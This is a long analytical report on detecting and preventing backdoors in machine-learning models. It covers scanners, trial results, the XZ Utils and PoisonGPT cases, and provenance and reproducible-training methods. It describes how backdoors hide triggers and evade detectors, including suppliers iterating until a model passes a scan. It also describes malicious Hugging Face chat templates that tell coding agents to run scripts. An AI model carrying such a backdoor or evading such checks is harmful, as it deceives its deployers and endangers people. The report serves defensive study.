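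- The other October paper steers any backdoor into a separate block during training, and the developer then turns that block off. In most tests, this left attack success between 0 and 10%.
- The March paper plants several known backdoors in copies of a suspect model, looks for components that they all use, suppresses those components and retrains the model slightly. It needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy for comparison.

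A buyer of a finished model can't use the method that works during training. The other two methods could help, but a 10% attack success rate is still high on a road. If the fleet's detector had the backdoor and somebody showed it the pattern 10,000 times a year, it would miss about 1,000 pedestrians a year.

### Inspecting the weights

Weight inspection needs no inputs, so it doesn't depend on triggering the backdoor. One approach compares a fine-tuned model with the original model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses this comparison to find behaviour added during fine-tuning without access to the fine-tuning data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare the two models neuron by neuron, which helped auditors find hidden behaviours. Both methods need the original model, and neither would reveal a backdoor already in it.

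Another approach is to train a classifier on models known to be backdoored or clean. Zeng and colleagues hid backdoors in a few neurons of a language model and tested a detector of this kind built by an AI agent. They used 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. For each model, the detector calculates five measures from the last layer, such as whether one neuron has unusually large output weights, and combines them into a probability that the model was edited. After training on 151 of the models, it flagged 32 of 35 edited test models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 unedited ones (9.7%).

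The false-alarm rate depended on knowing how the attack worked. Two of the five measures came from letting a language model examine the weights. Together they caught the same 91.4% of edited models but flagged 32% of clean ones. The other three came from the researchers' own method for making the edit, and adding them reduced false alarms to 9.7%. A backdoor made by another method might not show up in any of the five.

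### The TrojAI trials and a public contest

TrojAI ran the largest trials. From 2020, teams submitted detection software that testers ran on models the teams had never seen. Reese and colleagues list the AUC scores of three teams that used trigger reconstruction, including these:

| Task and date | Scores |
|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.61, 0.90, 0.93 |
| Judging the sentiment of text, April 2021 | 0.79, 0.94 |
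| Earlier language tasks combined, January 2022 | 0.75, 0.85, 0.92 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00, 1.00 |

The best scores were impressive, but teams usually had to rework their tools for each new kind of model. Detectors also tended to overfit, learning quirks of the training models that didn't carry over to others. Weight inspection was fast. It worked best on small models when the teams had similar models for comparison, and was much less effective on large ones.

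The perfect scores on language models came from backdoors whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Testers later took the four detectors that had scored 1.00 and ran them on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst were close to chance. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers had made little difference. An attacker who can present a trigger many times may accept an unreliable one, so a trial that leaves out weak backdoors can overstate a detector's value.

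A public contest at the 2024 SaTML conference tested whether people could recognise reconstructed triggers. Competitors worked on one image classifier with 16 backdoors, and 100 people tried to identify each reconstructed trigger from eight options. For the second-place entry, 92% recognised a clownfish patch and 82% a smiley face. Only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture applied to the whole image, which is worse than guessing. The competitors knew that the classifier was backdoored, so the contest did not measure false alarms.

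### Recovering triggers from language models

There are too many possible phrases to try each one as a trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a February 2026 Microsoft preprint by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, describes a way to shorten the search by making models repeat their training data. When given only the markers that normally come before a user's message, backdoored models often responded with examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger.

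The scanner collects 510 outputs in this way and picks out phrases that recur. It then puts each phrase in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the output becomes more predictable, it differs sharply from the usual answer, and the model processes the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten most suspicious phrases changes the model's behaviour. The phrase needn't match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

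The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence when triggered, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried BAIT, the tool that had won TrojAI's language-model round with a perfect score. It found 92% of the backdoored models in one family, 77% in another and 43% in a third. The tool hadn't changed, so its perfect score had depended partly on which models TrojAI used.

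The preprint on the Microsoft scanner mainly covers fixed phrases, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs sampled from the model had anything to do with the backdoor, so searching for repeated phrases would have been little help.

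Triggers can be hard to recover even for a defender who knows the payload. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, trained a few hundred backdoored models and found it easy to tell that something was odd about them. But their best method recovered the trigger only 42% of the time, and a standard search method and their own variant of it never did. The searches kept finding other phrases that produced the same bad behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

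### The chance of a backdoor after a scan

Suppose a buyer scans a million models, of which 1 in 1,000 is backdoored, with a detector that has Zeng and colleagues' rates.

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 914 | 96,903 | 97,817 |
| Passed | 86 | 902,097 | 902,183 |

Only 914 of the 97,817 flagged models are backdoored. That is about 0.9%, nine times the rate among all the models scanned. Among the models that pass, 86 are backdoored, or about 1 in 10,500.

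For most alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.09%. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating that would take roughly 3,300 clean models with no false alarms, and the trial had 31. An alarm is therefore a reason for a buyer to investigate. If the scanner also produces a trigger, the buyer can test it, though a trigger that works may exploit an accidental weakness rather than a planted backdoor.

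Zeng and colleagues also asked two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to audit all 217 models one at a time. The auditors could read the weights and run each model for up to two hours. The table uses the same prior of 1 in 1,000.

| Method | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.9% | 1 in 10,500 |
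| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 7.0% | 1 in 3,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 1 in 2,200 |

GPT-6 Astra's alarms are the most informative, but it never labeled a model clean. It returned no verdict on 99% of the clean models and 27% of the edited ones.

Lowering the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,500 would reduce the fleet's expected failure rate under attack to about 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, just under the limit for ordinary failures. A scan might take an afternoon, while the fleet's 270 million clean miles did nothing to lower the chance of a backdoor.

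But the figure of 1 in 10,500 depends on three missed models out of 35. With so few, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 2% to 23%, which puts the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan between about 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 3,900. The uncertainty is larger still because the edited test models were variants of the same three models that the detector had trained on. This detector also inspects language models, so the fleet would need something like ODSCAN, with its own error rates measured on backdoors that make the model miss pedestrians.

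The scan also helps only with backdoors like those in the trial. The detector might catch 91.4% of that kind but flag models with other kinds of backdoor no more often than it flags clean models.

| Share of possible backdoors that resemble those in the trial | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,500 |
| 90% | 1 in 5,400 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,800 |
| None | 1 in 1,000 |

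No trial can measure what share of plausible backdoors are of the kind it tested, because that depends on what attackers choose to do. If a company thinks half of them are of some other kind, a clean scan should lower its estimate of the chance of a backdoor by less than half.

### Whether practical detection is good enough

Many security engineers would accept these limits. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they gave up formal guarantees so that their scanner could handle large public collections of models. Real attackers may well use cruder methods than those in the proofs of undetectability. Hughes and colleagues found that simple ways of planting a backdoor often damaged a model's other behaviour, for instance by making it easier to persuade to break its safety rules. A scan that takes little compute and catches most crude attacks is worth running, and it forces an attacker to do more work.

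The fleet's company also has the advantage of knowing that it is looking for missed pedestrians. Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants, because many harmless phrases, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, also change a model's behaviour. The company can ignore most such phrases.

This is a good case for scanning, but the measured detection rate doesn't apply to an attacker who has the scanner. Suppose each new version of a backdoored model has an independent 8.6% chance of passing. A supplier with the scanner can make new versions until one passes, and deliver that one. This would take about 12 attempts on average. A buyer who runs the same scan will then always get a clean result. By Bayes' rule, that result raises the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 900, because some models without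 backdoors fail the scan and this supplier's model never does.

An attacker can also train against a detector directly. The test collection in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which reports Hughes and colleagues' results, includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. The paper concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models, but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

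A buyer can make tuning harder by using a scanner the supplier has never had access to and keeping the individual results private. Using several different scanners also helps. In TrojAI, combinations of detectors from different teams outperformed combinations from a single team, though the gains from combining detectors didn't always carry over to unfamiliar models.

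## Case evidence: the XZ Utils backdoor and recorded tampering with models

Researchers who test detectors know which models are backdoored, but real attackers don't disclose this. The best-documented discovery of a real backdoor comes from conventional software. In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, sent a public security mailing list a message titled *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). The backdoor, identified as CVE-2024-3094, was in XZ Utils, a compression program that comes with most Linux systems.

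### How the attacker gained control of the project

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch. Lasse Collin maintained XZ as an unpaid hobby. In 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over to a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems limited how much work was possible, and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. Cox thinks the complainers were probably fake identities created to pressure Collin, because their email addresses appear almost nowhere else.

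By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023, Jia Tan published a first release and, two days later, arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's automated testing service. In July, Jia Tan disabled a feature in that service's builds that the backdoor would later use. Cox acknowledges that this change may have been innocent, but an attacker who maintains a project can influence how others test it.

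### From a test file to the login program

The attack began in February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch. Jia Tan added most of the backdoor to the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The developers had long explained in the project's notes that they made many such files by hand, and that no better source existed than the files themselves. Reviewers therefore had little reason to examine them closely.

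The next day, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 as a release archive, which Linux distributors use to build their packages. The archive contained an altered build script that was not in the repository. Freund worked out most of what happened next.

1. The script checks that somebody is building a Debian or RPM package for a 64-bit Linux PC or server. Otherwise it does nothing, which probably made the backdoor harder for investigators to reproduce.
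2. It extracts code from the test files and builds it into liblzma, the XZ library.
3. On Debian, Fedora and some other systems, the program that accepts remote logins, sshd, loads liblzma indirectly.
4. As sshd starts, the backdoor redirects one of the functions that check login keys to its own code.
5. When somebody tries to log in with a key, the backdoor checks the request for a hidden command. If there is none, the login continues as usual.

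Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained the backdoor. They had mostly reached pre-release systems, such as Debian's testing branch and the Fedora 40 beta.

The backdoor would run a command only if it carried a valid signature made with the attacker's private key. Anthony Weems, a researcher quoted in the grugq's security newsletter, had to put a different key into the backdoor before testing it. Forging a signature in the scheme it used, Ed448, is designed to take about 2²²⁴ operations. Functional tests compare a program's outputs with the expected ones, so testers without the key could have tried logins indefinitely and seen only normal behaviour. Another researcher noticed that an outsider could replay a captured command on the machine it was signed for, but only after the attacker had used the backdoor there. The signature backdoor for classifiers that Goldwasser and colleagues described in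 2022 relies on the same principle.

### How Freund found it

Freund found the backdoor without ever triggering it. In a comment on *A backdoor in xz* (2024), an article on the Linux news site LWN, Freund describes running small speed tests and wanting the computer to be otherwise idle. But sshd was using a surprising amount of processor time on logins that failed immediately because the usernames were wrong. A profiler, which measures where a program spends its time, showed that the time was being spent in liblzma, but not in which function. Freund then remembered that a few weeks earlier Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, had reported an odd error during automated tests of PostgreSQL.

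With the backdoor, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Most of the extra time went to searching tables of function names in memory. The Valgrind errors appeared because the memory layout differed from the one the backdoor was written for.

Users of Red Hat's distributions had also reported those errors, starting on 4 March. Jia Tan published a fake fix on 8 March and quietly replaced the test files the next day with versions meant to stop the errors. Freund discovered the backdoor on 28 March, the same day that Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt version 5.6.1. Freund said the discovery "required a lot of coincidences".

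### Whether a model would give the same clues

The XZ backdoor slowed logins because it ran extra code. A backdoor in a network's weights needs no extra code, because the network does the same arithmetic whatever numbers the weights contain. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) notes that the seven-neuron edit described earlier changed nothing else in the model file or in the software that runs it.

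A model's side effects are more likely to appear in its behavior. In one setup, when the edited model generated text freely, it produced the payload in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger (about one in 700). An engineer who saw an agent issue an unexplained command would have a lead at least as good as Freund's. But the same model produced no payloads in the recorded sessions without the trigger, so a tester can't count on seeing one.

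There is no equivalent of Valgrind for weights. Valgrind can find errors in a program without a description of what the program is for, because some ways of using memory are wrong in any program. By contrast, any list of numbers of the right length is a valid set of weights. A checker can flag unusual weights, but being unusual doesn't make them errors.

Readable code helped once Freund became suspicious. Freund, who is not a security researcher, compared runs with the backdoor active and inactive to see where they diverged, then followed the instructions from there. Machine code is hard to read, but each instruction has a defined meaning, whereas the meaning of a single weight depends on all the others. Advanced AI agents only partly make up for the lack of readable code. They can spot anomalous edits to weights, as Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026)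 reports, but they failed to flag many edited models in the trial described earlier.

The mismatch between the archive and the repository could have exposed the XZ backdoor even if logins had not slowed down. But release archives often contain extra build files, so distributors would also have had to compare the script with its usual version. For a model, the nearest equivalent is to compare its weights with those of the model it came from. Microsoft advises doing this before deployment and after every update (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights, while the seven-neuron edit makes large changes to a few, so the comparison would work less well on a backdoor planted by fine-tuning.

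A difference from the original model doesn't mean much by itself either. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models. Uploaders have altered these models to stop them from refusing requests, so every one differs from its original.

### Where the comparison with XZ fails

Engineers can compare XZ's release with source code that people wrote and can review. The closest equivalent for a model's weights is the training data and code, but rerunning the training usually produces different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering unless the developer has made the process reproducible.

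The test files are the part of XZ that most resembles a set of weights. They were binary data with no readable source, and reviewers accepted them on trust. Collin's statement, *xz backdoor*, explains that these files were harmless without the activating code, which was never in the repository. Investigators could therefore isolate that code. In a backdoored network, the same weights can hold both the trigger and the payload, and may also contribute to the network's normal behavior.

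A model is also harder to repair. Collin could have purged the malicious files from the project's history by dropping eight recorded changes. A developer who discovers that a contributor poisoned the training data can't remove that influence from the finished weights in the same way. Debian withdrew the backdoored version within a day by returning to an older release. A company could also return to an older model, but only if it knew that the older model predated the backdoor.

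### The 2023 demonstration with an edited language model

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin edited the open language model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. Their method changes a model's weights to rewrite a single fact, and they intended to leave its other answers unchanged. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. Hugging Face disabled the copy after Huynh and Hardouin publicly announced that it was malicious.

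On ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. ToxiGen has nothing to do with the Moon, so this is weak evidence that the edit was hard to find. The edit was much cruder than a backdoor with a secret trigger, because anyone who asked the question would have seen the false answer. Huynh and Hardouin also had a commercial interest, since their company, Mithril Security, was developing a tool to prove where models come from. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes the episode as a proof of concept and a promotional stunt.

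Mithril Security later shared the model openly under its own name, as *gpt-j-6B*. On the model's page, Hugging Face marks one of the weight files "Safe". The label refers to a scan for malicious code, which would not detect a false fact or a backdoor in the weights.

### Malicious code in model files

Criminals distribute harmful model files, but most known cases involve ordinary malware. Microsoft treats malicious code in a model file as a separate problem from hidden behaviour in the weights, because conventional malware scanners can look for the code.

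The largest count comes from *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) describes the two methods in more detail. Both use the chat template, a short script that formats each prompt and is stored in the model file.

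| Models | Downloads | What the uploader added |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the account Mir2k | 1,946 | A Windows trojan after the weights, and later a template that makes every reply begin with a command to run it |
| Three from the account timdedid | 482 | A template that tells coding agents to download and run a script when the user types "What is" |

The second method has a real trigger and payload, but anyone who opens the template can read both. Not every download led to an infection, because Mir2k changed the template only on 26 November, and copies downloaded before then contained the trojan without the command that starts it. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models.

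A month earlier, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* ("They wanted to run Qwen2 but started a crypto farm") a wave of fake repositories on Hugging Face that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. One of the most popular contained no neural network.

### Insiders and deployed models

By the time of the attack, Jia Tan was an insider with permission to change the code and publish releases. Insiders can tamper with models too. In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research team's models. The company described disruption to its research but did not report a hidden trigger. The Hacker News points out that an attacker with a stolen account or access to the system that builds a model could edit weights just as an insider could.

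None of these cases is a confirmed backdoor that somebody planted in a deployed model's weights to do harm. Microsoft said in November 2026 that it had not seen attackers use the method of editing a few neurons, but this doesn't cover other methods. TrojAI's tests of public models had also found no coordinated attack.

### What the missing incident reports show

An incident gets onto such a list only if somebody discovers it, recognises it as tampering and reports it. Let d be the chance that this happens for a given backdoor, and b, as before, the chance that a model has one. The list is therefore evidence about b × d, not b alone.

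Suppose companies have deployed 30,000 models comparable to the invented fleet's detector, and nobody has reported a backdoor in any of them. By the 3/p rule, b × d is below 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence, so the limit on b depends on d.

| Chance that a backdoor would have been reported (d) | Upper limit on b |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 |
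| 0.1% | 1 in 10 |

The fleet's assumed figure of 1 in 1,000 is therefore compatible with an empty list if people would report no more than about one backdoor in ten. We can't estimate d from the XZ case, because nobody knows how many similar backdoors remain undiscovered. Known cases also come disproportionately from attackers who made mistakes. If Jia Tan's code had run faster and caused no memory errors, Freund would have had no reason to look at it.

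Frequent use makes discovery much more likely. If someone used the fleet's backdoor 10,000 times a year, the company would almost certainly notice the missed pedestrians. The absence of reports is therefore good evidence that nobody is using such backdoors on a large scale, but it does little to show that no dormant ones exist. A single use might also escape notice, because investigators would find that the detector had missed a pedestrian near a poster, and detectors without backdoors sometimes miss pedestrians too.

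A sceptic could reasonably argue for a low b where the likely attacker wants quick money. Researchers have warned about backdoors since 2017, but real criminals have been content with trojans and fake repositories, which work and require few resources. The argument is weaker for a safety-critical component, whose likely attacker may be more patient. Jia Tan spent more than two years on harmless patches and routine maintenance before adding the XZ Utils backdoor.

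## Records of how a model was made: provenance, reproducible training and attestation

Tests, proofs and scans all examine a finished model. A buyer can also ask the supplier to show how it made the model. If records prove that an honest process produced exactly these weights, the buyer doesn't have to search for a trigger.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's check

Programmers faced the same problem decades ago with compilers, which turn readable source code into an executable file that a computer can run. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a C compiler with two malicious additions. The first recognised the source code of the Unix login program and made the program accept a password Thompson knew. The second recognised the source code of the compiler itself and put both additions back in. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete the additions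 from the source. Every later version of the compiler would still contain them, but a reviewer who read all the source would find nothing.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a way to detect this using a second compiler from somebody else. The simplest version has three steps.

1. The second compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting program differs from the suspect executable, because the two compilers generate different instructions, but it should do the same job.
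2. That program compiles the same source code again.
3. The tester compares the result with the suspect executable, bit for bit.

Two compilers that do the same job should produce the same output from the same source, so an uncorrupted compiler passes. A compiler with Thompson's additions fails because the newly built compiler doesn't contain them. Wheeler proved that the method works and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the widely used GCC.

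The proof assumes that compiling the same source always gives the same result, and that the second compiler has no hidden code that affects the check. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code, so somebody still has to read the source.

With a model, the weights take the place of the executable. The source is the training data, the training code and the random numbers.

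### Signatures, build records and lists of ingredients

The records that are easiest to produce use hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing a single weight in the file changes the hash. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) points out that users of public model hubs can't tell whether an uploaded model is the one its developer meant to release. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that stores the hash of every file in a model in a digitally signed list.

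A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. Checking it would reveal that someone had edited a few neurons in a copy on a download site, but would not have protected a user who accepted a signature from "EleuterAI", the misspelled name in the PoisonGPT demonstration. The signature is also valid if the supplier planted a backdoor before signing. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication.

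A signed record can also describe how a model was made. Google (2023) proposed applying SLSA, a set of security levels for building software, to machine-learning models. SLSA's *Build* levels are as follows.

| Level | Record | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States who built the product, how, and from what main inputs | Catches mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service signs the record | Prevents tampering after the build |
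| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and from its signing keys | Prevents tampering during the build, including by insiders |

A build record of this kind could have revealed the mismatch between source and release in XZ Utils, but not the malicious test files, which a maintainer had put in the official source. The levels also don't cover a product's components. Ghaf's *SLSA Framework* notes that a Level 3 product can contain Level 0 parts, so a supplier could fine-tune a pretrained model of unknown origin and truthfully report Level 3.

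A list of the datasets, code and pretrained models that went into a model is most useful after somebody discovers a poisoned dataset, because companies can then find out which of their models used it. But a dishonest supplier can leave items off the list. To check it, an auditor has to show that the listed items produce the model's weights.

### Why retraining gives different weights

Repeating the training and comparing the results usually fails as a check, even when everybody is honest, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the additions.

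Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but still round. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and the order of addition depends on the type of GPU and how many are used. Each training step starts from the weights left by the one before, so the rounding differences build up.

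Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, trained a language model with 8 billion weights once on AMD chips and once on NVIDIA chips, using each vendor's software. Both runs started from the same weights and used the same data in the same order, but their training losses, which measure prediction error, differed from the first step. The median difference on web text was 0.75%, and the largest was 13%.

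An auditor could accept retrained weights that are close to the originals but not identical. Under a 2021 scheme called proof of learning, the trainer saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, at intervals during training. The auditor repeats the training between some of them and allows for small differences. Other researchers soon found ways to forge these records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) explains that a forger can choose supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the finished model. A forger can also construct training examples that push the weights in the desired direction, or join two separate runs and invent checkpoints to cover the gap.

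Choi and colleagues added two defences. First, they calculate the random seed from a hash of the dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one training example changes both, and a forger can't tailor the data to weights already chosen. Second, they test a checkpoint on the data that came immediately before it. They found that a model briefly memorises the examples it has just seen, so a genuine checkpoint does unusually well on this data and an invented one doesn't.

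Checking 1% of the data in this way takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. In experiments on a model with 124 million weights, the method detected training runs that had been joined together and checkpoints that had been invented. But Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors, because it misses small additions to the data and small changes to the weights. As few as 250 poisoned documents have been enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

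### Retraining to the last bit

To catch changes that small, the auditor needs to reproduce the weights exactly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that does the arithmetic with extra digits and rounds after each layer. This removes most differences between GPUs, but if one GPU calculates 7.4999 and another 7.5001, the results still round to 7 and 8. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded numbers near a rounding boundary, and the auditor copies those decisions where necessary.

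Both sides also store hashes of the weights at regular intervals. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from halfway through training, then keep halving the interval that contains the first disagreement. With 1,000 checkpoints, they find it in about ten comparisons, and a judge needs to rerun only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

The method gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The main drawback is storage, since the image classifier needed about 96 megabytes of rounding records per step, or roughly 7.5 terabytes for the whole run. A dishonest trainer might also falsify some rounding decisions. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer couldn't plant a backdoor of their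 choice this way, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

Another approach is to make every chip add numbers in the same order, as *Verde* (2025) does. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues used this method in *OPEN-1B* (2026) for the entire pretraining of a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens of text. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and compare the hashes.

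Rhyner and colleagues instead make the order of addition irrelevant. They train with 4-bit numbers, whose products are whole multiples of a small unit. If a sum is small enough, the chip can hold every intermediate total without rounding. Their software checks whether each sum meets this condition and recalculates the others exactly by other means. Over 200 steps, the 8-billion-weight model stayed identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips.

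| Method | Largest model trained | Training time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million weights, fine-tuning only | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| *Verde* | 1 billion weights | About 1.6 times |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion weights, full pretraining | 5.2 to 6.8 times |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 8 billion weights for 200 steps | 1.1 to 1.6 times with larger inputs |

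The last column is only a rough guide, because each team compared its method with a different version of ordinary training. Rhyner and colleagues' range also includes timings for a model with 14 billion weights.

Few auditors could afford to repeat a whole pretraining run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many people to check individual steps. Their run had roughly 85,000 steps. If a supplier had hidden 250 poisoned documents in 250 different steps, an auditor who repeated a random 1% of the steps would have a 92% chance of repeating at least one poisoned step. If the supplier had instead edited the weights at a single step, the chance of repeating that step would be 1%. To rule out such an edit, auditors together have to repeat every step.

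The software used for the audit can also hide a backdoor. Donaghy and colleagues' replay depends on their company's arithmetic library. If that library contained malicious code, an auditor who used it would reproduce the same result, just as Thompson's compiler reproduced its additions. Wheeler's remedy would be to repeat the training with software from a different team. Exact sums should make this easier because they have only one right answer, but Rhyner and colleagues tested only their own software.

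### Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of which program ran on which data. This is called hardware attestation, and it means the buyer doesn't have to repeat the training. NVIDIA's H100 GPU offers such a protected area. Srivastava and colleagues note that using it slows training, and that buyers lose all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. A supplier who trains on its own GPUs has plenty of time to attempt this extraction.

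A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that the supplier carried out a calculation correctly, and it doesn't require a trusted chip. The buyer can check it quickly without seeing the data or the weights. In ZkAudit, a system covered in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the supplier commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request further calculations on the hidden data, such as a search for a known poisoned file.

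These proofs take a lot of computing. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a network with 10 million weights. Their own method took six seconds. At 22 minutes a step, a run of 78,000 steps would take more than three years to prove. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) concluded that such proofs had become feasible for useful but limited models.

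Later work reduced the computation needed by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only the training of a small adapter, at about 17 seconds a step, or 47 hours for 10,000 steps. A laptop can check the final proof in a fifth of a second. But the proof doesn't cover the training of the original model, which may already have a backdoor. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a model reaches a stated score on public text. A backdoored model can reach the same score, so the proof gives the buyer little more than a trustworthy test result.

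### Who chooses the random numbers

Even a proof that covers every training step can miss a backdoor if the supplier chose the random numbers, as with Goldwasser and colleagues' cosine backdoor. An auditor who repeats the training with the same numbers gets the same backdoored weights.

The supplier therefore shouldn't be free to choose the random numbers used in training. A public generator can expand a short seed into all of them. Donaghy and colleagues use one that calculates each number from the seed and its position in the sequence, so every machine gets the same numbers. The cosine backdoor needs a large set of numbers that all fit one secret vector, and a well-designed generator would practically never produce such a set by chance.

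The supplier could still try many seeds and keep the most useful one. Choi and colleagues' scheme lets the trainer add a 32-bit number to the dataset's hash, which gives about 4 billion choices. A buyer can prevent this by supplying a random number after the supplier has published hashes of its data and code. Both sides then calculate the seed from the hashes and that number. The supplier can't predict the seed when it prepares the data, and can't change the data afterwards without changing the hashes.

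This would also stop a supplier from planting a hidden vector in a network's first layer, as Bogdanov and colleagues did, so the supplier would have to search for one like anybody else.

### Which record exposes which attack

The table shows whether a buyer who checks each kind of record would discover the tampering.

| How the backdoor gets in | Supplier's signature | SLSA Level 3 record | Choi and colleagues' tests | Exact replay of every step |
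|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples in a declared dataset | No | No | No | No |
| Poisoned examples that the supplier conceals | No | If it lists every input | Large amounts only | Yes |
| Malicious code in the declared training program | No | If a reviewer spots it | If a reviewer spots it | If a reviewer spots it |
| Random numbers chosen by the attacker | No | No | Yes, except for a choice among seeds | If the seed comes from elsewhere |
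| A backdoored pretrained model | No | No | If the tests cover pretraining | If the replay covers pretraining |
| Weights edited before signing | No | Yes | Large edits only | Yes |
| Weights edited after signing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A malicious compiler for the vehicle's hardware | No | No | No | No |

Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can do as well as exact replay if they cover every step. Attestation also requires that nobody has stolen a chip's key.

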